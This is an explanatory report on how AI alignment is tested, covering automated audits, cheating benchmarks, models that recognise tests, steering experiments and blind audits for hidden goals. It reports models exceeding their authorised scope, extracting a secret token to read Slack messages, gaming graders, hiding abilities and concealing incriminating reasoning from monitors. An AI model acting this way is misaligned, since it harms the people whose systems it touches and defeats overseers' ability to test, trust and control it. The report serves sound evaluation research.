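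Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The Italian news report *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* (Punto Informatico) also links the suspension to this kind of behaviour. Without the failure rates and the test design, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor or OpenAI had raised its standard.

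### Audits run by other models

People can write only a limited number of scenarios by hand. In an automated behavioural audit, one model generates the scenarios, the target model acts in them and a judge scores the transcripts. Anthropic released two such tools in late 2025.

Petri explores many kinds of behaviour. A person writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the target hides a mistake from its manager". An auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the user, invents the results of the target's tool calls and adapts as the conversation develops. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. A second version, released in January 2026, added scenarios and a check on how realistic they were. The British institute tested Astra with an internal version of a related tool, Inspect Petri, and other models simulated every tool result.

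Bloom measures one behaviour in depth. The tester describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes many scenarios meant to bring it out, runs them and reports how often and how strongly it appeared. Bloom is better suited to estimating how common a known problem is, while Petri is better suited to finding unexpected ones. As with other deliberately chosen test cases, the rates don't show how often customers will see the behaviour.

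Testers need to check the judge's scores against human scores. Anthropic reported that the scores of Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, so the judge put the transcripts in nearly the same order as people did. The correlation doesn't show whether the judge correctly separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would have a perfect rank correlation but could still raise many false alarms.

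ImpossibleBench offers a stricter check because its impossible tasks can only be passed by cheating. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to find the cheating in these transcripts. On the short problems, the judges caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating. On the larger software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. Some of the transcripts they missed contained a plausible excuse for the forbidden change. A judge's accuracy on simple transcripts is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on long ones.

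False alarms can also distort a comparison between two models. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for these tasks, while another model simulated the tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063 per cent) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135 per cent). If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of tasks, about 27 of the flags for each model would be false. The true counts would then be about 7 and 46, making Astra's count 85 per cent lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's instead of 53 per cent lower. There are few enough flagged tasks for people to read them all. OpenAI says that the monitor's highest-severity alerts have all been either mistakes or responses to artificial tests of the monitor.

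Missed cases could distort the comparison in the other direction. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts by their actions alone would help find such cases, though at rates this low the sample would have to be very large.

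It also helps if someone other than the developer chooses the scenarios, because developers tend to write tests for faults they have already seen in their own models, and a rival will test for different ones. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic, which used an automated auditor for part of the work, found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse. Because each developer designs its tests around its own models, a model's score on a rival's tests isn't directly comparable with the scores of the rival's models.

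### Whether contrived scenarios show goals or role-play

Critics object that such tests show only that a model can continue a story. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of fiction, where an unguarded key or an incriminating email usually matters to the plot. If a tester plants one and the model uses it, the model may be continuing the story that the scene suggests, and its behaviour would then reflect the tester's script more than the model's goals.

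Some evidence supports this. When Anthropic used Petri in 2025, some models tried to report a fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the sea. They seemed to respond more to the narrative pattern than to any harm. In the British test, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute accepts that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the results are much weaker evidence about real targets. It is running further experiments on this evaluation awareness.

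The main reply is that role-play can do real damage if the model has real tools. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The effect on the organisations it reached was the same whether Claude was pursuing a goal or playing a hacker. OpenAI's system card adds that, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had gone out of scope after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated. A model's belief that its target is simulated therefore does little to protect real systems.

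These incidents only partly refute the objection, because they show what models do when they think, or say, that they are in a simulation, not what they would do if they were certain that the target was real. The objection is strongest against claims about motives and weaker against claims about behaviour under stated conditions, such as the claim that a model attacked out-of-scope targets in 12 per cent of runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet.

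Testers can also check whether role-play explains a model's behaviour. They can remove the dramatic details while keeping the opportunity and the incentive, or keep the drama and make the forbidden act useless for the task. If the model is following the story, its behaviour should change with the dramatic details. If it is following an incentive, it should stop when the act no longer helps. Testers can then repeat the comparison with different plots, since one story may have an odd feature that nobody noticed.

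Models can also be checked on ordinary work, which isn't designed to provoke misbehaviour. When OpenAI replayed staff tasks, serious flags were far rarer than failures in the contrived tests, but some of the behaviour was similar. In one task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, although nothing in the conversation permitted it to extract the token.

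## Checking whether a model behaves differently when it is tested

A behavioural test is informative only if the model behaves in the test much as it will in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave differently in the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs that it takes for real work and in 1 per cent of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test runs, the tester will measure a rate of

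0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent, although the rate in real use is 10 per cent. The error can also go the other way. A model may misbehave because it has recognised a simulation in which nothing has consequences, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out. Recognition may also change nothing, so testers have to measure its effect on behaviour as well as how often it occurs.

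### Asking the model

The simplest measurement is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Guessing would give 0.5.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions to suit the model, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each developer of closed models did better than its predecessors.

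Some of this success may come from recognising which model wrote the transcript. When six models judged coding sessions that the same six had produced, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like, although all the sessions were real. Differences between the models that wrote the sessions explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues therefore recommend taking the real conversations from the same family of models as the judge.

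They treat the result as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes the model answers honestly. A high score doesn't show that the model thought about being tested while doing the original task.

### Counting stated suspicion

Testers can instead measure the share of runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this share rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over training, while *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10 to 15 per cent in behavioural audits. Such different figures for one model suggest that the share depends heavily on the scenarios.

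A model can also suspect that it is being tested when the conversation is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3.5-27B suspected a test in 9.5 per cent of its responses to WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. It did so in 14.0 per cent of responses to HarmBench's forbidden requests and only 0.5 per cent on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents. A tester therefore needs the rate on real conversations as a baseline.

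A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it spontaneously | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, although recognition on request had more than tripled.

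For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a broader category, "verbalized metagaming", which covers any written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Astra never attacked the off-limits target in the hacking exercise, but it verbalized metagaming in at least half of the runs, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. A lower count in a future model wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, because that model's written reasoning may reveal less, as OpenAI found with Astra.

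### Comparing suspicious with unsuspicious runs

To find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, a tester might compare the runs that mention a test with those that don't. The comparison can mislead, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the more extreme ones. In this invented example, suspicion has no effect at all:

| Requests | Runs | Runs with stated suspicion | Refusal rate, suspicious or not |
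|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 1,000 | 600 | 90% |
| Mild | 1,000 | 100 | 30% |

The model refuses in 570 of the 700 suspicious runs (81 per cent) and in 630 of the 1,300 others (48 per cent). Suspicion seems to raise refusals by 33 percentage points only because most suspicious runs involve extreme requests.

Comparing repeated runs of the same prompt removes this problem, but a run in which the model happens to dwell on the danger of a request may still be more likely both to mention a test and to end in a refusal. The kind of suspicion also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) separated runs in which Qwen3-32B thought the user was testing its abilities from those in which it thought the user was testing its limits. The model complied more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities, by 24 to 46 percentage points, so a single awareness rate can hide this difference.

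A better method is to edit the model's reasoning. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences about being tested into the reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, and let the models continue. As a control, they inserted sentences unrelated to testing. Overall, the edits had little or no effect on the answers. Sentences inserted a third of the way through made almost no difference, but those inserted at the very start made answers to political questions 11.3 percentage points more likely to be noncommittal. The models may have settled on an answer early and mentioned the test afterwards. A model may also still recognise the test after a sentence about it is deleted, so these experiments measure the effect of saying "this is a test" more than the effect of recognising one.

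### Making the test more like real use

Another approach is to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a method in 2025 in which the tester takes a real conversation, deletes the assistant's last reply and has the model under test write a new one. OpenAI used the same idea when it replayed its staff's programming tasks.

The earlier turns in a replayed conversation keep the style of the model that wrote them. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8.4 to 11.3 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Testers also have to simulate the results of any new tool calls. Ordinary conversations rarely give a model an opportunity for serious misbehaviour, so testers still need invented scenarios.

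Adding realistic detail to these tests may not be the best use of a tester's time. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A convincing set of company emails won't help much if nobody would give an AI agent the task. Convincing tests are possible, at least for programming. When the British institute mixed its simulated coding tasks with records of its own staff using a coding agent, models asked to tell them apart did little better than chance.

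### Changing the internal representation of a test

With access to the weights, a tester can try to change the model's recognition of a test while leaving the prompt alone. The usual method is activation steering:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test or real use, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user".
2. Record the model's activations on each prompt at a chosen layer.
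3. Average the differences between the pairs to get a direction, *v*, that points from "test" towards "real use".
4. Add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model works on the actual test:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength of the steering. If misbehaviour rises when the tester steers the model towards "real use", the model may have been behaving better because it recognised the test.

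The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that a similar experiment modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse outside tests than in them. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users.

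The direction may also represent something besides "this is a test". In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this by finding neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model mentioned a test. Holding 5,000 of them at their ordinary average reduced how often models said they suspected a test to at most 1.4 per cent, from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent depending on the model and test.

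In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in runs where it had never mentioned a test. Removing the text in which the model said it suspected a test explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall. When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned while stated suspicion stayed low. A tester who had seen only the first result could have attributed the change to evaluation awareness, although it came largely from weakening refusal directly.

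Steering can also damage the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some steering strengths. Models may also notice steering. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect it, and the best detected it 95.5 per cent of the time with no false alarms. This doesn't show that models notice steering without such training.

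A steering experiment therefore needs controls. The tester should repeat it with a random vector of the same size, check that the model can still do ordinary tasks, and measure refusals of harmful requests in conversations that the model already treats as real. If steering lowers those refusals too, it is probably doing more than stopping the model from treating the conversation as a test.

### Reading awareness from activations

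White-box access might also reveal that a model recognizes a test even when its answer doesn't mention one. Heidari and colleagues used the steering direction as a probe, scoring each prompt by how far its activations lay along *v*. At the best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open models they studied. But its scores were almost unrelated to whether the model's answer mentioned a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

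Separating two collections of prompts is easier than establishing that a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To establish that, researchers need cases where they know whether the model took the prompt for a test, and Donnelly and colleagues built a model to provide them. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that put the sign § in an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning.

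The sign appeared in 5.0 per cent of answers on HarmBench and in 94.3 per cent when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, so it seems to be linked to the idea of a test. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with ten probes and two other families of methods, but none did consistently better than chance.

This result is discouraging because the model relied on fairly obvious cues. However, without that statement in the prompt, it used the sign mostly on exam-like questions, at a rate of 99.7 per cent on one general-knowledge test, so the experiment provides less evidence about suspicion in safety tests. For now, a probe that detects no suspicion is not evidence that the model mistook a test for real use.

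### Blind audits for hidden objectives

The best way to check whether auditors can find a hidden goal is to plant one. Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted a reward model (the program that scores answers during training) would rate highly, and to hide this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was.

Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to label. The fourth team had only an API and failed. This fits the argument for deeper access, but if access made no difference and one team failed at random, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with only an API.

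In a later, less successful audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team received five models, two of which hid their abilities on certain tests. In 160 person-hours, using transcripts, prompting and probes of the models' activations, the team classified only one model correctly. It flagged all three honest models and missed one of the dishonest ones. Some honest models had harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, that set off the probes. In another 80 hours, when the team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both dishonest models, but it sometimes improved honest ones too, so it is better for measuring a model's real ability than for proving that the model was hiding it.

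In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audit many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

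| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Another model writes varied prompts, and the target writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Summaries of Petri's automated audits | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

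White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but hurt performance on the hardest. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. In other cases, a tool supplied the right clue but the investigator misread it.

These results are compatible with those of Marks and colleagues, because the AI investigator could not search the training data and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. But they show that access alone is not enough. Average success rates also ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles a goal that arises by accident.

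### What to report when awareness is high

One option is to give no verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A tester who does publish a result should include:

- the rate of stated suspicion in each scenario, with the judge's error rates and the rate on real conversations;
- how often the model identifies the test when asked afterwards;
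- the rate of misbehaviour with and without stated suspicion, compared within each scenario;
- the effect of any steering, with its controls.

The tester should also recalculate the uncertainty. Finding no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent runs would normally put the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate at 0.3 per cent. If the model mentioned a test in 800 of them, only the other 200 provide much evidence of how it acts when it believes the work is real, and the bound rises to 1.5 per cent. If it also recognised the test in half of those 200 without saying so, the bound is 3 per cent.

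## What a model-level result says about a deployment

A model may behave differently in a product than in a test, even if it never detects that it is being tested, because the company that builds the product adds its own prompts, tools and filters. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good test score therefore does not justify a claim about a deployed product.

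### Why the weights do not settle the behaviour

They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding around them, such as prompts, memory, retrieval, tools and the interface. C is the context: who the users are, what they use the product for and who oversees it.

In their example, two medical products use the same model. Product A passes each question, such as one about a drug interaction, straight to the model and returns its first answer. Product B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The weights are identical, so no test of the weights alone can distinguish the two products.

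Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine its value. Here the same M is compatible with at least two values of B, so M doesn't identify B. To infer B from M, a tester has to fix S and C or show that they make no difference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence: model, response, interaction and deployment. Their model level covers what training does to the weights. They place tests that score outputs under fixed inputs at the response level, which includes most of what other researchers call model-level testing.

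### The benchmark audit and the stress test

Two trained coders scored 16 benchmarks on their coverage of eight aspects of how people work with a deployed AI system. A benchmark got 0 for an aspect it didn't cover, 1 for partial coverage and 2 for measuring it explicitly. All 16 got 0 for verification support, meaning help for users who want to check an answer. For steerability, the user's control over how the model reaches its answer, τ-bench got 1 and the other 15 got 0.

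The audit shows what benchmarks leave out, but it does not show that deployed products fail in those respects. Its eight aspects come mostly from research on human-computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a list from another field would have produced a different audit.

They then tested whether the missing measurements would matter. Three models each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. Coders who didn't know which system prompt the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2. The table gives the average scores for verification support on the 12 questions that left out important details.

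| What the system prompt asked for | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain answer | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Questions about missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| A plan for the user to approve first | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. It asked for almost exactly what the coders were scoring, so the result mainly shows that Claude followed this instruction and GPT-4o did not. Llama's scores varied, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The test changed only the system prompt and involved no tools, retrieval or real users. Still, the results give a company reason not to assume that a prompt that improved one model will improve another.

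### Bounds that survive the argument

Even if a test of the weights can't identify a product's exact failure rate, it might still show that the rate can't exceed some number. Vishwarupe and colleagues allow for this with a general rule that evidence at one level gives "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels.

The paper's own results contradict the rule that a model's score with the plain prompt is an upper bound on what a product could achieve. Claude scored 0.42 with the plain prompt and 2.00 with another. The medical example is also evidence against the rule, since product B is safer than the bare model.

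A model-level score is a bound on a deployed product's score only if the rest of the product can change the result in just one direction. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests, and a product adds a filter that can block answers but not alter them. The product can't give harmful answers to more than 40 of the same 100 requests, apart from random variation. If the product also asks the model again whenever the filter blocks an answer, the bound no longer holds, because a second attempt may get a harmful answer past the filter. A search tool can also raise the rate by supplying facts that aren't in the model's weights.

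Training a model with differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence it. The same limit applies to the answers of a chatbot built on the model, whatever prompts, tools or filters the company adds, unless the record also reaches the chatbot by another route, such as a document store that contains a copy.

### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

A failure in a test is evidence about every deployment in which the same input reaches the model and the same output reaches a person. The chance of harm from one attempt is roughly

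*a* × *p* × *b*

The chance that an input causes a failure in deployment is *a* × *p* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the input reaches the model intact, *p* is the chance that the model then gives the bad output, and *b* is the chance that this output gets past any safeguards. With *a* = 0.5, *p* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, the chance is 2 per cent. A test that finds the failure shows that *p* is above zero, so the company has to make *a* or *b* very small or change the model.

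"The same input" means everything the model receives, including the system prompt. A failure that a tester found with an empty system prompt may disappear or become more common under the company's own prompt. The failure is therefore a good warning, but its rate in the test doesn't predict its rate in deployment.

A pass is much harder to transfer. Suppose 200 companies use a model, each with its own system prompt, and a tester runs 1,000 trials under one prompt without a failure. Another 10,000 trials under that prompt would tighten the bound on that company's failure rate but provide little information about the other 199. The tester would do better to pick 60 of the prompts at random and run enough trials under each to detect a reliable failure. If none appeared, the share of prompts that reliably cause failures would probably be below about 5 per cent. This method works only for deployments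 that the tester can list and sample, so it can't cover products that companies have yet to build.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a broader argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to get someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent project deadline. The model never sees the web page or attachment that makes the email malicious, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

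This is a problem for testers who include fraudulent emails among their forbidden requests. A model that refuses whenever a request mentions fraud will pass the test, but an attacker will get the same email by asking for a polite reminder about a deadline. This isn't a jailbreak, because the model should normally fulfil such a request.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their claim mainly about misuse. They think it also applies, less strongly, to many cases of bias, accidents, reward hacking and adversarial input. They accept that studying models makes sense for one harm outside their scope, people's reliance on wrong legal or medical advice.

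Even for misuse, they make exceptions for outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this example because a model can't detect whether the person agreed. Copyrighted text is an imperfect exception too, since a publisher may legitimately ask for a passage from its own book. A test can establish, without any context, that the weights can reproduce the passage.

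Narayanan and Kapoor still think adversarial testing is useful. They want testers to use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare defences such as email scanners. They would prefer outsiders to run these tests, because a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. If it found one it couldn't remove, it would have to admit to releasing the model knowingly.

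Another response is to give the system the context the model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are, for example through their institution, because an affiliation is harder to fake than a harmless purpose in a prompt.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it makes sense to intervene sometimes on the model and sometimes on the system or its context, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where AI safety can be judged, which is partly a different question from O'Keefe's about where to improve it, so both positions can be right about the same case. For example, removing duplicates from the training data can reduce memorisation in every product built on the model, although the harm from any remaining leak depends on the product.

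### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have long had to decide how much they can learn from testing a part outside its machine. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" for developers' work on a model's general abilities and behaviour, and "downstream" for the traditional analysis of a product in the setting where people use it. Downstream engineers would treat the same humanoid robot differently in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, the robot must limit how hard it touches frail people. In the factory, the most important protection may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance.

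The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a part "out of context". McDermid and colleagues report from experience with an electric motor that this is difficult. The car might have a motor for each wheel, for the rear wheels only, or on the rear axle, and covering every possibility was more complicated than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model can go into far more kinds of product than a motor can.

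They also compare failure rates. Safety-critical industries may allow one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while jailbreaks in published tests often succeed tens of per cent of the time. Whether such a model is acceptable depends on its use. If 20 per cent of attacks succeed and one request in 10,000 is an attack, there are 20 successful attacks per million requests, and safeguards that stop 95 per cent of them would meet the target of one in a million. If one request in ten is an attack, the safeguards would have to stop 99.995 per cent.

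McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream testers list the general ways in which a model goes wrong, and that downstream engineers work out what each could cause in their product. They describe this as a subject for research, not an established method. It would let engineers use a model-level failure without assuming that it makes their product unsafe. For the insurance company, a model that recites memorised phone numbers might lead to an angry customer calling an adjuster at home. For a program that can only sort letters into six departments, the same fault would cause no harm.

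### Robustness, leakage and goal alignment compared

These positions do not apply equally well to the three properties.

**Robustness.** Whether a change to an image makes the model fail depends on the model's weights, and adversarial training reduces such failures by adjusting those weights. But the product determines what reaches the model. Suppose a certificate covers changes up to a size of 0.64, but the product's software doubles the contrast of each photograph first. A change of 0.4 in the photograph then reaches the model as 0.8, outside the guarantee. For language models, resistance to jailbreaks matters most when the request is recognisably harmful. When the harm depends on what the user does next, as with phishing, even perfect resistance would not prevent misuse.

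Model-level tests are most informative about leakage, because memorised text is in the weights before anyone builds a product. Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument still applies to how often users will see that text. A clean result also doesn't cover documents, conversation histories or system prompts that a company adds later. To claim that its product doesn't leak personal data, the company has to test those as well.

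**Goal alignment.** The non-identifiability argument weakens model-level results most here, because part of the goal is usually outside the weights. The invented shop's £50 refund limit was in the model's instructions, so no test without those instructions could show whether the model respects it. The wording of instructions also greatly affected both cheating in ImpossibleBench and GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the British test. A model-level failure is still a useful warning, since a model that ignores one kind of limit may ignore others. A pass supports a claim about how the model behaves under the tested instructions and incentives, but not a general claim that it is aligned.

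### What testing the system adds

Singapore's AI Safety Institute sets out how to test a complete system in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). Testers should use the system as customers do, with the same tools, memory, filters and guardrails, but in an environment isolated from live services. The test cases should resemble the product's real work, so a program that writes medical notes should be tested on summarizing consultations, not on multiple-choice questions.

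A system test can find faults that have no equivalent in the model alone. An agent may process the wrong refund, exceed its permissions or report an action it didn't take. The Singapore institute therefore recommends scoring both the outcome and the steps that led to it, and comparing the agent's actions with its reports of them. It also recommends listing failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur. For other failures, the tester can compare the product with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. When the system fails a test, testing its components separately shows which one to fix.

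The institute acknowledges that such results are hard to compare between deployments. A company choosing between two models before it has built anything still needs a test that keeps everything around the model the same. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose as a compromise that laboratories test their models inside the same few standard scaffolds.

How much an interface matters is partly an empirical question. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put the same 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT's website and through OpenAI's API, with and without web search. They asked each question three times under each of the four conditions, for 4,812 responses. The questions included items from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety.

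| Questions | Web search | Correct through the API | Correct through the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API did better without search and the website did better with it, so a tester who used only one setting could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. On BBQ, the differences between the API and the website were not statistically significant.

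Much of the variation was unrelated to the interface. On BBQ without search, two responses to the same question disagreed 8.9 per cent of the time within the API, 10 per cent within the website and 13 per cent between the two. Repeating each question is therefore as important as testing both interfaces. With search on, the sources differed much more than the answers did, and only about 4 per cent of the web pages cited in the responses to a question appeared in both the API and the website.

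Encarnación and colleagues studied one model family during one week, using a website whose system prompt they couldn't see. They can't tell which component caused the differences. Their multiple-choice questions also don't resemble most chatbot conversations, so the study compares two systems without showing how either performs in a real deployment.

The safety of an answer can depend on who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated the safety of other models' advice on health and money. The answers averaged about 5 out of 7 when the judge was given no information about the user, but the same answers averaged about 3 when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Kempermann and colleagues did not check these scores against a large set of human judgements, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The principle is still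 easy to accept, because advice to skip meals to save money is more dangerous for a person with diabetes.

Adding some of the user's circumstances to the prompt did not close the gap, even when professionals chose the most relevant facts. A tester studying a deployment therefore needs to know who its users are as well as what they type.

### How to write and judge a report

Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a reporting template with fields for the level of the claim, the evidence at the model and interaction levels, the scaffolding, the context and the scope of the conclusion. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. An evaluator using the template would report that model M got a particular score with a particular scaffold in a particular context, rather than that "model M is aligned". The table below adds the details that matter most for robustness, leakage and goal alignment.

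| Item | What a good report gives | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The dated release and numerical precision | Only a product name |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and how many requests they blocked | "Default settings" |
| Access | What the testers could see and change | A label such as "grey-box" with no explanation |
| Budget | Attempts per request, money and expert time | A success rate without the number of attempts |
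| Interval | A range that allows for related prompts and judge errors | No failures, reported as a failure rate of zero |
| Awareness | How often the model mentioned or recognised the test, and whether its behaviour changed | No check in a test of goals |
| Level | Whether each claim concerns the model, the system or the deployment | A conclusion about customers from a test without the product |

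In the insurance company's case, a report might make three separate claims. Suppose testers ask the model for the private numbers of 300 randomly chosen adjusters, try 100 times for each, and get the correct number for 30 of them. The model-level claim is that this version, without safeguards and with 100 attempts per adjuster, reveals the numbers of 10 per cent of adjusters (95 per cent confidence interval 6.6 to 13.4 per cent).

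The testers then repeat the requests in the complete chatbot, and no number gets past its filter. At the system level, they can claim that the same attack probably works for fewer than about 1 per cent of adjusters while this filter is in place. This result supports releasing the chatbot with the filter far more than it supports giving another company the weights.

The deployment-level claim would be about how often real customers obtain private numbers. Neither test measures this, so the report should mark it "not measured" until the company has suitable usage records. If the company later replaces the filter, the model-level result still holds, but someone has to repeat the system test.

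A reader can check a report by asking which test supports its most important conclusion. If the conclusion is about the chatbot but the only test used the bare model, the report needs either another test or a narrower conclusion. A report with several entries marked "not measured" may be more useful than one with a single high score, because the company can see from it what to test next.

### What European law requires

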